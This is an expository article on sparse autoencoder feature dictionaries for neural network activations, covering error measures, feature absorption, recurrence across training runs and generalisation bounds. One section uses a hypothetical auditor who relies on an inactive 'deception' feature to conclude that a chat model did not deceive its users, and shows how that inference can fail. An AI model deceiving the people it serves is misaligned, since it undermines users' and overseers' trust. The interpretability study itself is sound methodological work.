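# Generalisation and stability of feature dictionaries learned from neural network activations

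## What it means for a feature dictionary to generalise

A feature dictionary is a set of directions in the space of a neural network's activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, fit these directions so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates the network's activations on a given input. They use dictionaries because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes individual neurons a poor guide to what the network represents.

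A researcher learns the dictionary from a finite sample and then uses it on inputs outside that sample, for instance to check whether a language model is dealing with a certain topic. This raises the questions of whether the dictionary describes new inputs as well as it described the old ones, and whether a second training run would have produced the same directions. A dictionary can describe new inputs equally well even if a second run would have produced different directions, and the reverse is also possible.

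### Activations, codes and sparse autoencoders

An activation is the vector of *n* numbers that a network computes at a chosen layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word) or one image patch. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google used in much of this research, *n* is 2,304. Dictionaries usually hold many more than *n* directions because of the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this superposition. Only *n* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *n* dimensions, so some of the features must then overlap. The network can still work despite the overlap as long as few features are active at once.

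The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a code *z* of *p* strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of *x*:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{j=1}^{p}z_j\,d_j .$$

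The columns $d_1,\dots,d_p$ of the decoder matrix are the dictionary. A feature is one such column together with the encoder's rule for how strongly it is active on an input. The function σ sets most strengths to zero, and *k* stands for the number (for some designs, the average number) that remain. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets *b* to minimise a loss over *m* sampled activations:

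$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|_2^2+\lambda\,S(z_i)\Big).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises codes with too much activity, and λ sets how much accuracy the researcher gives up for sparsity.

The common variants differ mainly in σ and *S*. The ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm). *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that this penalty also reduces the strengths of features that should be active. The TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values for each activation and needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained it with up to 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. The BatchTopK SAE, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the largest values across a whole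 batch, so each activation has *k* active features only on average. After training, it uses one fixed threshold instead. The JumpReLU SAE, from *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features directly.

A TopK SAE uses *k* features on every activation, however unusual, while an SAE with fixed thresholds can use more or fewer. With fixed thresholds, Bussmann and colleagues saw a single active feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Error on unfamiliar inputs is therefore hard to interpret without the number of active features.

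### Three measures of error

Reconstruction error is the distance $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2$, which researchers usually square and average over many activations. It depends on the scale of the activations, so comparing raw values across layers or models is not very informative. It also depends heavily on how much freedom the dictionary has. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches *n*. They add that, at the other extreme, an infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1 could place a feature at every possible activation, which would give no error but also no structure.

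Explained variance removes the scale by dividing the squared error by the variance of the activations:

$$\text{explained variance}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a constant guess at the mean. It can fall below 0 on inputs far from the training data. Its denominator is the variance of the activations in the evaluation data, so the same absolute error gives a higher score on a varied corpus than on a uniform one.

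The measure doesn't account for how much a direction affects the network's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an SAE had 593 features near one high-variance direction. Beyond the first token, replacing the activation's component along that direction with the component from another input barely changed the model's output.

High explained variance also doesn't guarantee that the features are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, built each activation from about 20 of them, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 features. When all directions were equally frequent, three of four architectures explained about 0.67 of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, found only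 3 of the 3,200 directions to within a cosine of 0.8. (The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.) TopK found 99.9% of them, so the failure is not inevitable. With uneven frequencies, which are closer to those in real text, TopK found 43% and the others between 7% and 9%, while explained variance was 0.71. An explained variance of about 0.7 leaves room for better reconstruction, but the four-dimensional example below shows that even zero error doesn't guarantee the right features.

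Patched loss brings the network's behaviour in. The researcher replaces the activation by its reconstruction, lets the network finish its computation, and measures how well it still predicts the next token. One can report the increase over the original loss, or a "loss recovered" score such as the one that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H^{*}-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

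Here $H^*$ is the patched loss, $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Using $H_0$ as the baseline inflates the score, because a language model with a zeroed activation predicts so poorly that almost any reconstruction does better. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction patched in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

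Patched loss is also an average over tokens, so it hardly changes when the dictionary completely misses a behaviour that appears once in a hundred thousand tokens. Karvonen and colleagues call a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy "necessary but not sufficient", and the same seems true of good scores on all three measures.

### Three claims and a silent feature

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chat model deceives its users. Using an SAE trained on web text, the auditor finds a feature that is active on passages about lying. The feature's activation is zero throughout a thousand chat transcripts, so the auditor concludes that no deception took place. That inference is good only if several conditions hold.

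The dictionary must describe activations outside its training sample. Let *P* be the distribution that supplied the *m* training activations. The claim is that the expected error $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$ on new activations from *P* is small. The generalisation gap is the amount by which this expected error exceeds the average error on the training sample. If the gap is large, the trace of deception may lie in the remainder $x-\hat{x}$, which no feature covers, and the auditor then learns very little from a feature being inactive. Every use of a dictionary beyond its training sample depends on this claim, even when the new inputs are also web text.

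The auditor also needs the error to be small on chat transcripts, which come from a different distribution *Q*. Accuracy on *P* does not guarantee this. A direction along which web text hardly varies adds little to the training loss, so training is unlikely to produce a feature for it, but conversations may vary a great deal along that direction. Even if the dictionary contains suitable directions, an encoder fitted to web text may assign them the wrong strengths. A claim that a dictionary generalises must specify *Q*, because distributions can differ from *P* in many ways, and a good result on computer code, for example, is no evidence about transcripts.

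The remaining claim is that the features themselves recur, so that the deception feature would come back if the auditor trained the SAE again with another seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. A common rule counts two features from different dictionaries as a match when their cosine is at least 0.7. Using this rule, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that many features of GPT-2 recur in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Researchers need features to recur before they can speak of "the network's feature for deception", compare features between studies, or treat the dictionary as an inventory of what the network represents. If the silent feature does not recur, it may be a peculiarity of one training run.

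If the auditor has labelled examples of deception, a feature that rarely misses on them is a useful detector whether or not another training run would find it. But dictionaries are most attractive where nobody has such labels, and there the auditor has to rely on the feature being more than an accident of one run.

Even when all three claims have been established, a feature can be inactive on inputs that have the property it seems to represent. Karvonen and colleagues describe features that activate on, say, 95% of the tokens beginning with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. This is called feature absorption, and Shi and colleagues present an argument by Chanin and colleagues that shows how it arises without any loss of accuracy.

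Suppose the perpendicular unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ represent "begins with S" and "is the word *short*". Since $w_2$ occurs only with $w_1$, the activation is 0, $w_1$ or $w_1+w_2$. A dictionary with columns $w_1$ and $w_2$ reconstructs all three, and on *short* both of its features are active, with activations that sum to 2. A dictionary with columns $w_1$ and $w_1+w_2$ also reconstructs all three, provided that its encoder switches the first feature off whenever $w_2$ is present. Its feature activations on *short* then sum to only 1 (or √2, if the columns must have unit length). The L1 penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, even though its "begins with S" feature is inactive on *short*.

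Chanin and colleagues found an example in a dictionary trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B. A feature for words beginning with S did not activate on the token for *short*, and a feature for that particular word carried the spelling information instead. Removing the word's feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores behind its predictions), while removing any other feature had an effect of less than 0.5. This example involves only one spelling feature in one dictionary, but if a deception feature failed to activate in the same way, the auditor could not detect it from an error measurement.

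### Two exact dictionaries with no feature in common

A small example makes it plain that accuracy and recurrence are separate. Let *n* = 4 and *p* = 8. Dictionary A consists of the coordinate axes with both signs, $\pm e_1,\dots,\pm e_4$. Dictionary B consists of the rows of a 4 by 4 Hadamard matrix (a matrix of ones and minus ones with mutually perpendicular rows), divided by 2 and again with both signs:

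$$h_1=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad h_2=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad h_3=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad h_4=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Both signs are needed because strengths cannot be negative. Each set of four rows is orthonormal, so every vector satisfies $x=\sum_i (h_i\cdot x)\,h_i$, and the same holds for the axes. The feature $h_i$ is active when $h_i\cdot x$ is positive, and $-h_i$ is active when it is negative. At most four of the eight features are therefore active at once, and the reconstruction is exact for every vector. An SAE can do this with encoder rows equal to the features, zero offsets and a ReLU.

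Dictionary A represents $x=(3,-1,2,0)$ as $3e_1+1(-e_2)+2e_3$, and dictionary B represents it as $2h_1+3h_2+1h_4$. Both codes have three active features with strengths 3, 2 and 1, so their sparsity penalties are the same.

Every feature has length 1, and every entry of every $h_i$ is plus or minus one half, so the cosine between a feature of A and a feature of B is always 0.5 or −0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, no feature of A has a match in B, so recurrence fails completely even though the error is zero on any new sample from any distribution.

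The difference matters to an auditor checking for a behaviour that corresponds to $e_4$. With dictionary A, the auditor sees that both $e_4$ and $-e_4$ are inactive on this input and correctly concludes that the behaviour is absent. Dictionary B has no feature whose inactivity would show this. In B, the fourth coordinate is zero only because the contributions of three active features, 1, −1.5 and 0.5, cancel. The only inactive direction in B, $h_3$, corresponds to something else.

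Setting *k* = *n* makes reconstruction trivial in the example, but for some data the conclusion also holds under a tighter limit. Suppose the activations follow a distribution that looks the same in every direction, such as a standard Gaussian, and each dictionary may use only its two strongest features. A rotation of the space carries A into B and leaves the distribution unchanged, so the two dictionaries have the same average error, which is no longer zero, and the same average penalty. No amount of held-out data could show that one is better on either measure. Any theorem that guarantees a unique dictionary has to assume something about the data that rules this case out.

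Real activations are not this symmetrical, but parts of the space may come close. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the features that do not recur across runs lie largely in subspaces that do, and they suggest that different runs learn different axes for the same region. A and B in the example likewise span the same four dimensions and differ only in their axes.

### The order of the checks

The first check is to measure the SAE's error on held-out data, which are inputs from the training distribution that the researcher kept out of training. This requires little more than running the network and the SAE on those inputs, and interpreting the other checks depends on the result. If the error is already high on held-out web text, a high error on chat transcripts cannot be attributed to the transcripts. Likewise, two badly fitted dictionaries may contain different features just because the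 fit is bad.

The same measurement on the inputs of actual use comes next, with the held-out figure as the baseline.

Repeated training comes last, mostly because it takes a lot of compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train each dictionary, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for their main experiment. Feature comparisons are also easiest to interpret when the dictionaries are equally accurate, because a difference in accuracy then can't explain a mismatch.

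The checks are ordered by how much work they take and which ones depend on others, not by importance. Someone who only wants a compact approximation of activations from familiar text can stop after testing on held-out data. A researcher who plans to publish a named feature of a network needs the repeated runs, but can postpone the check on other inputs if the work stays within the training distribution.

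## Bounding the error on new inputs from the training sample

Researchers in signal processing and statistics learned dictionaries from images and other signals well before anyone applied the method to neural networks, and they proved limits on how much worse a dictionary can do on new data. *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning* (Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein, 2010) bounds the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a dictionary's average error on its training sample and its expected error on a new example from the same source. The bound is uniform, meaning that it holds at once for every dictionary of a given size. It depends on the activation dimension *n*, the number of features *p* and the number of training activations *m*, and it assumes only that the examples are independent and have a fixed length.

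### Why the bound must hold for every dictionary

If a researcher picks a dictionary before looking at the sample, its average error over *m* activations is an average of independent numbers, so for large *m* it is very close to the expected error. Training removes this guarantee because it selects the dictionary for its low error on that sample. For example, if the number of dictionary elements *p* equals *m*, a dictionary that copies every training activation has no training error, whatever its error on new activations.

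Vainsencher and colleagues prove a bound for all dictionaries, so it covers whichever one training returns. A bound for only the dictionary that fits the sample best might not apply to the trained dictionary, because no known algorithm always finds the best fit.

They assume that every activation and every feature has length 1, and that the absolute strengths in a code sum to at most λ. (In the SAE loss, λ was the weight of the sparsity penalty. Here it is a cap on the code.) The error of a dictionary *D* on an activation *x* is the distance that remains after choosing the best code within the cap:

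$$h_D(x)=\min_{\|a\|_1\le\lambda}\|x-Da\|_2 .$$

It always lies between 0 and 1, because a code of zeros leaves the whole of *x*, which has length 1.

### From one dictionary to all of them

The proof replaces the infinitely many possible dictionaries with a finite list, bounds the gap for every dictionary on the list, and then adds the cost of the replacement. This works because similar dictionaries have similar errors. Suppose that each feature of *D′* lies within ε of the corresponding feature of *D*, and let *a* be the best code for *x* under *D*. Using the same code with *D′* moves the reconstruction by at most

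$$\|(D-D')a\|_2\le\sum_{j=1}^{p}|a_j|\,\|d_j-d'_j\|_2\le\lambda\varepsilon .$$

The error under *D′* therefore exceeds the error under *D* by at most λε. Swapping the two dictionaries gives the same bound in the other direction.

How long must the list be? The smallest number of points that puts every member of a set within a given distance of one of them is the set's covering number. A dictionary has *np* entries, and a standard result about balls in *np* dimensions says that $(4/\varepsilon)^{np}$ dictionaries are enough to have one within ε, feature by feature, of any other. To bring the errors within ε, the features must be within ε/λ, so the list needs at most

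$$N=\left(\frac{4\lambda}{\varepsilon}\right)^{np}$$

members. For each single dictionary on the list, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample average is misleadingly low:

$$\Pr\Big(\mathbb{E}\,h_D-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m h_D(x_i)>u\Big)\le e^{-2mu^2}.$$

The chance that this happens for at least one of the *N* dictionaries is at most the sum of the separate chances, $N e^{-2mu^2}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to $e^{-t}$ and solving for *u* gives

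$$u=\sqrt{\frac{np\ln(4\lambda/\varepsilon)+t}{2m}} .$$

So with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, no dictionary on the list has a gap larger than *u*. The trained dictionary will usually not be on the list, but its error differs by at most ε from that of a dictionary that is, both in expectation and on the sample. This adds 2ε to the gap. With ε = 1/√*m*, and with the square root split into two, the result is Theorem 4 of Vainsencher and colleagues. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, every dictionary with features of length 1 satisfies

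$$\mathbb{E}\,h_D\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m h_D(x_i)+\sqrt{\frac{np\ln(4\lambda\sqrt m)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{t}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac4m}.$$

The proof nowhere uses negative strengths, so the bound also holds when the strengths cannot be negative, as in an SAE.

### The bound for dictionaries of realistic size

Suppose a researcher trains a dictionary with *p* = 16,384 features on a billion independent activations of dimension 768, as in the smallest version of GPT-2. A reasonable value for λ is 10. If an activation of length 1 is a combination of 64 roughly perpendicular features, the squares of the strengths sum to about 1, so the strengths sum to at most about √64 = 8.

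The decoder then has *np* ≈ 12.6 million entries, and the logarithm is 14.05. The main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12{,}582{,}912\times14.05}{2\times10^9}}\approx0.30 .$$

The two remaining terms together add about 0.0001 at 99% confidence. For a dictionary fixed before the researcher drew the sample, Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a gap of about 0.00005. Nearly all of the 0.30 is therefore the price of covering every dictionary, since the list has about *e* to the power of 177 million members. (A test on held-out data avoids this price, because training has already fixed the dictionary.)

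The trivial error is 1, so a gap of 0.30 is large but still informative. Training usually minimises the squared error, and squaring only adds a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which leaves the main term at 0.30. Suppose the activations have a mean near zero and the dictionary explains 70% of their variance on the training sample, so its squared error is 0.3. If each new activation gets its best code, the bound guarantees a squared error of at most about 0.6 on new activations, which means the dictionary explains at least about 40% of their variance.

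The bound no longer guarantees anything useful for a larger dictionary. With *n* = 4,096, *p* = 131,072 and 8 billion activations, *np* is about 537 million, the logarithm is 15.09 and the main term is 0.71. Adding a squared error of 0.3 gives 1.01, which exceeds the error of 1 for a dictionary that reconstructs nothing. The bound is weaker than before because the decoder is almost 43 times as large, while the sample is only eight times as large.

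The main term shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 40 billion independent activations for the smaller dictionary and about 1.9 trillion for the larger one. The cap λ matters much less because it appears only inside the logarithm. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 increases the smaller dictionary's main term from 0.30 to 0.34.

These figures are upper limits on the gap, not estimates of it, so a value of 0.71 means only that this argument can't rule out that the dictionary has overfitted.

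### Bounds that scale differently

Maurer and Pontil (2010), in *K-Dimensional Coding Schemes in Hilbert Spaces*, had already bounded the gap without using the dimension *n* at all. Their setting is any method that approximates data by a linear map applied to codes from a fixed set, which includes principal component analysis, k-means clustering and sparse coding. In the form in which Vainsencher and colleagues restate it, their bound on the squared error has the main term

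$$\frac{p}{\sqrt m}\left(14\lambda+\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln(16m\lambda^2)}\right).$$

This is useful when *n* is far larger than *p*, or infinite. Feature dictionaries have many more features than dimensions, so *p* is much larger than *n*. The bound grows in proportion to *p*, whereas the covering argument's bound grows in proportion to √(*np*). The cap λ also multiplies the bound instead of appearing inside a logarithm. For the smaller dictionary above, the bound is about 74, while the maximum possible error is 1.

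Maurer and Pontil also show that the rate 1/√*m* is the best possible in general, because known lower bounds for k-means clustering have that rate. A better proof could still improve the dependence on *p*. For k-means, which corresponds to a dictionary with one active feature of strength 1, the upper bound grows as *p*/√*m* and the lower bound as √(*p*/*m*), and they report that nobody knew which was tight. For 16,384 features the two rates differ by a factor of 128, so some of the pessimism in these numbers may come from the proofs rather than the dictionaries.

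SAEs with an L1 penalty don't cap the code, but the covering argument also works with a penalty. Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues (2014), in *On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning*, bound the gap for the whole objective, half the squared error plus a penalty, when each activation has its best code. They first limit how fast the objective can change with the dictionary. They can do this because the best code never does worse than a code of zeros, which limits its penalty and therefore the sum of its strengths. The bound then follows from a cover of the dictionaries and Hoeffding's inequality, as before. It holds for activations anywhere in the unit ball and for a wide range of penalties, and it scales as √(*np* ln *m* / *m*).

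That work specialises a general framework for matrix factorisations from Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*. Liu, Tao and Xu (2016), in *Dimensionality-Dependent Generalization Bounds for k-Dimensional Coding Schemes*, point out that the framework's bound can be looser than theirs because it multiplies ln *m* by a second logarithm, while theirs adds the two. Both bounds have *np* under the square root.

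Another line of work tries to improve on 1/√*m*. An error between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so when the error is small, its average over the sample also fluctuates little. Vainsencher and colleagues use this to obtain a "fast rate" of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\,h_D\le(1+\eta)\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m h_D(x_i)+O\!\left(\frac{np\ln(\lambda m)}{m}\right),\qquad \eta>0 .$$

The gap now shrinks as 1/*m* apart from a logarithm, but the bound multiplies the training error by slightly more than one. Their constants include a factor of 480², and they value the result for the general behaviour it implies, not its numbers. Balasubramanian, Yu and Lebanon (2012), in *Smooth Sparse Coding via Marginal Regression for Learning Sparse Representations*, give a version with much smaller constants, setting η to 0.1 and multiplying the last term by 9. They derive it from a proposition they credit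 to Vainsencher and colleagues. Their version applies to a variant of sparse coding that averages errors over similar inputs, and it requires nearly perpendicular features.

The table applies these bounds to the smaller dictionary, with *n* = 768, *p* = 16,384, *m* = 10⁹ and λ = 10. In Seibert and colleagues' bound, λ = 10 corresponds to an L1 penalty with weight 1/10. For Balasubramanian and colleagues' bound, the table sets the norm of the averaging kernel to 1 and ignores how overlapping features loosen the bound.

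| Bound | What it limits | Growth of the main term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vainsencher and colleagues, Theorem 4 | distance, at most 1 | √(*np* ln(λ√*m*)/*m*) | 0.30 |
| Seibert and colleagues | half the squared distance plus penalty, at most 0.5 | √(*np* ln *m*/*m*) | 0.84 |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | averaged distance | *np* ln(λ*m*)/*m*, plus 10% of the training error | 2.8 |
| Maurer and Pontil | squared distance, at most 1 | λ*p*/√*m* | 74 |
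| Vainsencher and colleagues, fast rate | distance, at most 1 | *np* ln *m*/*m*, plus a share of the training error | over 3,800 |

Only Theorem 4 gives an informative bound at this sample size. The fast rates would eventually give a smaller main term, but they suit dictionaries with a very small training error, which SAEs don't have. At a training error of 0.5, the extra 10% of training error in the fast-rate bounds adds 0.05 to the bound. The fast term of Balasubramanian and colleagues falls below the main term of Theorem 4 only from about 10¹¹ activations, where Theorem 4 already limits the gap to about 0.03.

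Liu and colleagues also give a bound that shrinks with the training error, but they note that it is looser than their basic bound when the squared error exceeds 1/4. This is the case for an SAE that explains 70% of the variance, since its squared error is 0.3.

### When the code may use only *k* features

A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but not the sum of their strengths. As a result, a small change in the dictionary can have a large effect when some features are almost parallel or almost opposite.

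For an example with *k* = 2, take the features $-e_1$ and $d=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,e_1+\varepsilon e_2$, which point in nearly opposite directions. Together they reconstruct $e_2$ exactly:

$$e_2=\frac1\varepsilon\,d+\frac{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}{\varepsilon}\,(-e_1).$$

With ε = 0.01, both strengths are about 100. If $e_3$ replaces $e_2$ in the definition of *d*, the feature moves by only 0.014, but the pair can no longer represent any part of $e_2$. The error on $e_2$ then jumps from 0 to 1 if no other feature helps represent it. Vainsencher and colleagues prove that such jumps are possible for any *k*, *n* and *p*, so the covering argument fails unless the strengths stay small.

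Their remedy is to consider only dictionaries whose features are close to perpendicular. They measure this with the Babel function, which takes one feature, adds up its *k* largest absolute inner products with other features, and reports the highest such sum in the dictionary:

$$\mu_k(D)=\max_{|\Lambda|=k}\;\max_{i\notin\Lambda}\;\sum_{j\in\Lambda}|\langle d_i,d_j\rangle| .$$

It is 0 for perpendicular features and reaches *k* only if the dictionary repeats a feature, up to sign, at least *k* + 1 times. If $\mu_{k-1}(D)\le\delta<1$, any *k* features are far enough from linear dependence that some best code has strengths summing to at most *k*/(1 − δ). This number can take the place of λ in the earlier proof. The cover then has at most $\left(4k/(\varepsilon(1-\delta))\right)^{np}$ members, and with ε = 1/√*m* the main term becomes

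$$\sqrt{\frac{np\,\ln\!\big(4k\sqrt m/(1-\delta)\big)}{2m}} .$$

For the smaller dictionary with *k* = 64 and δ = 1/2, this is 0.32, only slightly more than before. The difficulty is the condition on the Babel function.

Even a random dictionary of this size is far from meeting the condition. The inner product of two random directions in 768 dimensions is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1/√768 ≈ 0.036. By the usual normal tail estimate, the 63 largest of a feature's 16,383 inner products with the others lie more than 2.9 standard deviations from zero and average about 3.2. Their sum is roughly 63 × 3.2 × 0.036, or about 7, but the condition requires a sum below 1. For a typical feature the sum passes 1 at the eighth inner product, so the condition could hold only for *k* up to about 8.

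Vainsencher and colleagues prove that almost all random dictionaries satisfy the condition when the dimension *n* is high enough. For 63 inner products and 16,384 features, their upper bound on the probability that the sum exceeds 1/2 is about 49,000 when *n* = 768. The bound is uninformative until it falls below 1, which happens only when *n* reaches about 26 million.

Learned features are likely to overlap more than random ones, and feature absorption is enough to break the condition. Suppose a dictionary contains a feature $w_1$ for "begins with S" and two features for particular words, $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1+w_3)/\sqrt2$. The inner products of $w_1$ with the word features are 0.71 each and sum to 1.41, so the condition fails for every *k* of 3 or more. It also fails for every *k* of 2 or more if a dictionary contains both a feature and its negative, even though the two need never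 be active together.

For *k* features without the condition on the angles, the best upper bound that Vainsencher and colleagues knew was of order $\binom{p}{k}n^2/m$. With *p* = 16,384 and *k* = 64, the binomial coefficient is about 10¹⁸⁰. They leave open whether the best possible bound is any larger for unrestricted dictionaries than for nearly perpendicular ones. A researcher can avoid the problem by measuring the sums of strengths that an SAE produces and using Theorem 4, which doesn't need the condition, with a λ above those sums. The λ can be well above them, because increasing it loosens the bound only slightly.

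### What the theorem leaves out for an SAE

Theorem 4 concerns the best possible code for each activation, whereas an SAE uses the code that its trained encoder computes. On the training sample, the best codes have an error no larger than the SAE's as long as the SAE's codes stay within the cap, so a researcher can put the SAE's training error into the bound. On new activations, a bound on the best codes' error does not bound the SAE's error, which may be larger. The theorem guarantees that a good code probably exists for a new activation, but the encoder may not compute it, and the SAE's error may then be far above the bound.

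The covering argument extends to a ReLU encoder but gives a looser bound. If each encoder row together with its offset has length at most 1, the decoder has no offset, and errors above 1 count as 1, then each strength is at most √2. Moving every encoder row and every feature by at most ε changes each strength by at most √2ε and the reconstruction by at most 2√2*p*ε. The number of parameters rises from *np* to (2*n* + 1)*p*, and 2√2*p* replaces λ. The same steps then give a main term of about 0.53 for the smaller dictionary and 1.3 for the larger one. Longer encoder rows would raise these numbers slightly through the logarithm. The extension fails for TopK and JumpReLU encoders because their output can jump when a feature crosses the threshold, however little the encoder has moved.

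The assumption of unit length also affects the bound. If a few activations are 50 times as long as a typical one, the errors range up to 50 typical lengths, and the main term grows from 0.30 to 15 typical lengths. Rescaling every activation to length 1 removes this problem, but the error is then measured relative to each activation's own length. The theorem also requires independent activations. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so a billion of them provide less information than a billion independent draws.

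A brief search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no bound on reconstruction error proved for SAEs themselves, though several results come close. In 2013, Mehta and Gray gave a bound that accounts for a sparse encoder through how much its codes change when the dictionary changes. *Deep Unfolding* (2025), a survey of networks whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative algorithm, describes a bound by Behboodi and co-authors for such networks when they recover sparse codes. That bound grows only logarithmically with the number of layers. It is relevant to SAEs because a ReLU encoder resembles one such layer.

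Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Tight Rademacher Bounds for Sparsely Activated Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of *p* ReLU units, at most *k* of them active on any permitted input. They bound the Rademacher complexity of this class, which measures how well its networks can fit random signs on *m* inputs. A bound on this complexity also limits the generalisation gap. Apart from logarithms and a term for the offsets, their bound grows as √(*pk*/*m*) and doesn't depend on the input dimension *n*. For *k* = 64 and *n* = 768, this is about 3.5 times smaller than √(*np*/*m*), ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for suitable inputs, so the dependence on the total number of units remains even when few are active on each input, because different inputs can use different units.

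Two things prevent a direct application to SAEs. These networks output a single number, while an SAE outputs *n*. The limit of *k* must also hold for every input in a domain fixed in advance, and Li and colleagues warn that observing sparsity on the training set is not enough. This is demanding for a ReLU encoder. Without offsets, for example, each unit with nonzero weights is active on exactly one of *x* and −*x* for almost every *x*, so a network with at most *k* active units on the whole ball can have at most 2*k* such units.

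In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use an SAE to bound a language model's prediction loss. They freeze both networks and vary only the pool of features. If *P* features out of *p* are active anywhere in the data, the logarithm of the number of possible pools is at most *P* ln(*ep*/*P*). For *p* = 16,384 and *P* = 10,000 this is about 15,000, compared with 177 million for the cover of all dictionaries. They report bounds better than a random guess from about 50,000 evaluation samples, for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. The logarithm is this small because the dictionary is already fixed, so the bound doesn't limit the error that comes from learning the dictionary on a finite sample. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model's loss would give a tighter bound.

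## How much one training example can change the dictionary

A uniform bound covers every dictionary of a given size, including the many that training would never return. Another way to bound the generalisation gap is to study the training procedure itself. A procedure is algorithmically stable if removing any one training example barely changes the result. Training then can't have fitted that example much better than it would have fitted a new one, so the training error must be close to the expected error. In a feature dictionary, the error can stay the same while the features change, so it matters which of the two is stable.

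### Uniform stability and the generalisation gap

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, compare a model trained on a sample *S* of *m* examples with a model trained on *S* without its *i*-th example. Training has uniform stability β if the loss ℓ on any example *x* differs between the two by at most β:

$$|\ell(A_S,x)-\ell(A_{S\setminus i},x)|\le\beta\qquad\text{for every } S,\ i \text{ and } x .$$

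Here $A_S$ is the model that training returns. For a dictionary, ℓ is the reconstruction error. If the loss lies between 0 and *M*, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A_S,x)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell(A_S,x_i)+2\beta+(4m\beta+M)\sqrt{\frac{t}{2m}} .$$

The term 2β limits the average gap. A training example $x_i$ and a new example $x'$ from the same distribution are interchangeable, so the expected loss on $x_i$ after training on *S* equals the expected loss on $x'$ after training on *S* with $x'$ in place of $x_i$. The average gap is therefore the average difference in the loss on $x'$ between training on *S* and training with that replacement. The replacement removes one example and adds another, and each step changes the loss by at most β.

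The last term bounds how far the gap can be from its average. Swapping one example changes the expected loss by at most 2β and the training loss by at most 2β + *M*/*m*, so it changes the gap by at most 4β + *M*/*m*. McDiarmid's inequality then gives the square root. It extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to any function that no single example can change much.

Neither *n* nor *p* appears in the bound. With *M* = 1, a billion examples and 99% confidence, β = 1/*m* limits the gap to about 0.00024, compared with 0.30 from the uniform bound for the smaller dictionary in the previous section. If β is 1/√*m* instead, the limit is about 6.1, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. More examples don't help in that case, because the factor 4*m*β grows as fast as the square root shrinks. The stability constant β must therefore fall faster than 1/√*m* for the bound to approach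 zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable only when β falls as 1/*m*.

### Why sparse regression is unstable

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) prove in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that a sparse learning algorithm can't have this kind of stability. Their main example is the lasso, linear regression with an L1 penalty on the weights. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights instead, is stable but not sparse.

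The argument requires only a weak form of sparsity. When two input columns are identical, some optimal solution must give weight to at most one of them. The lasso meets this condition because its penalty depends only on the total weight of the two columns.

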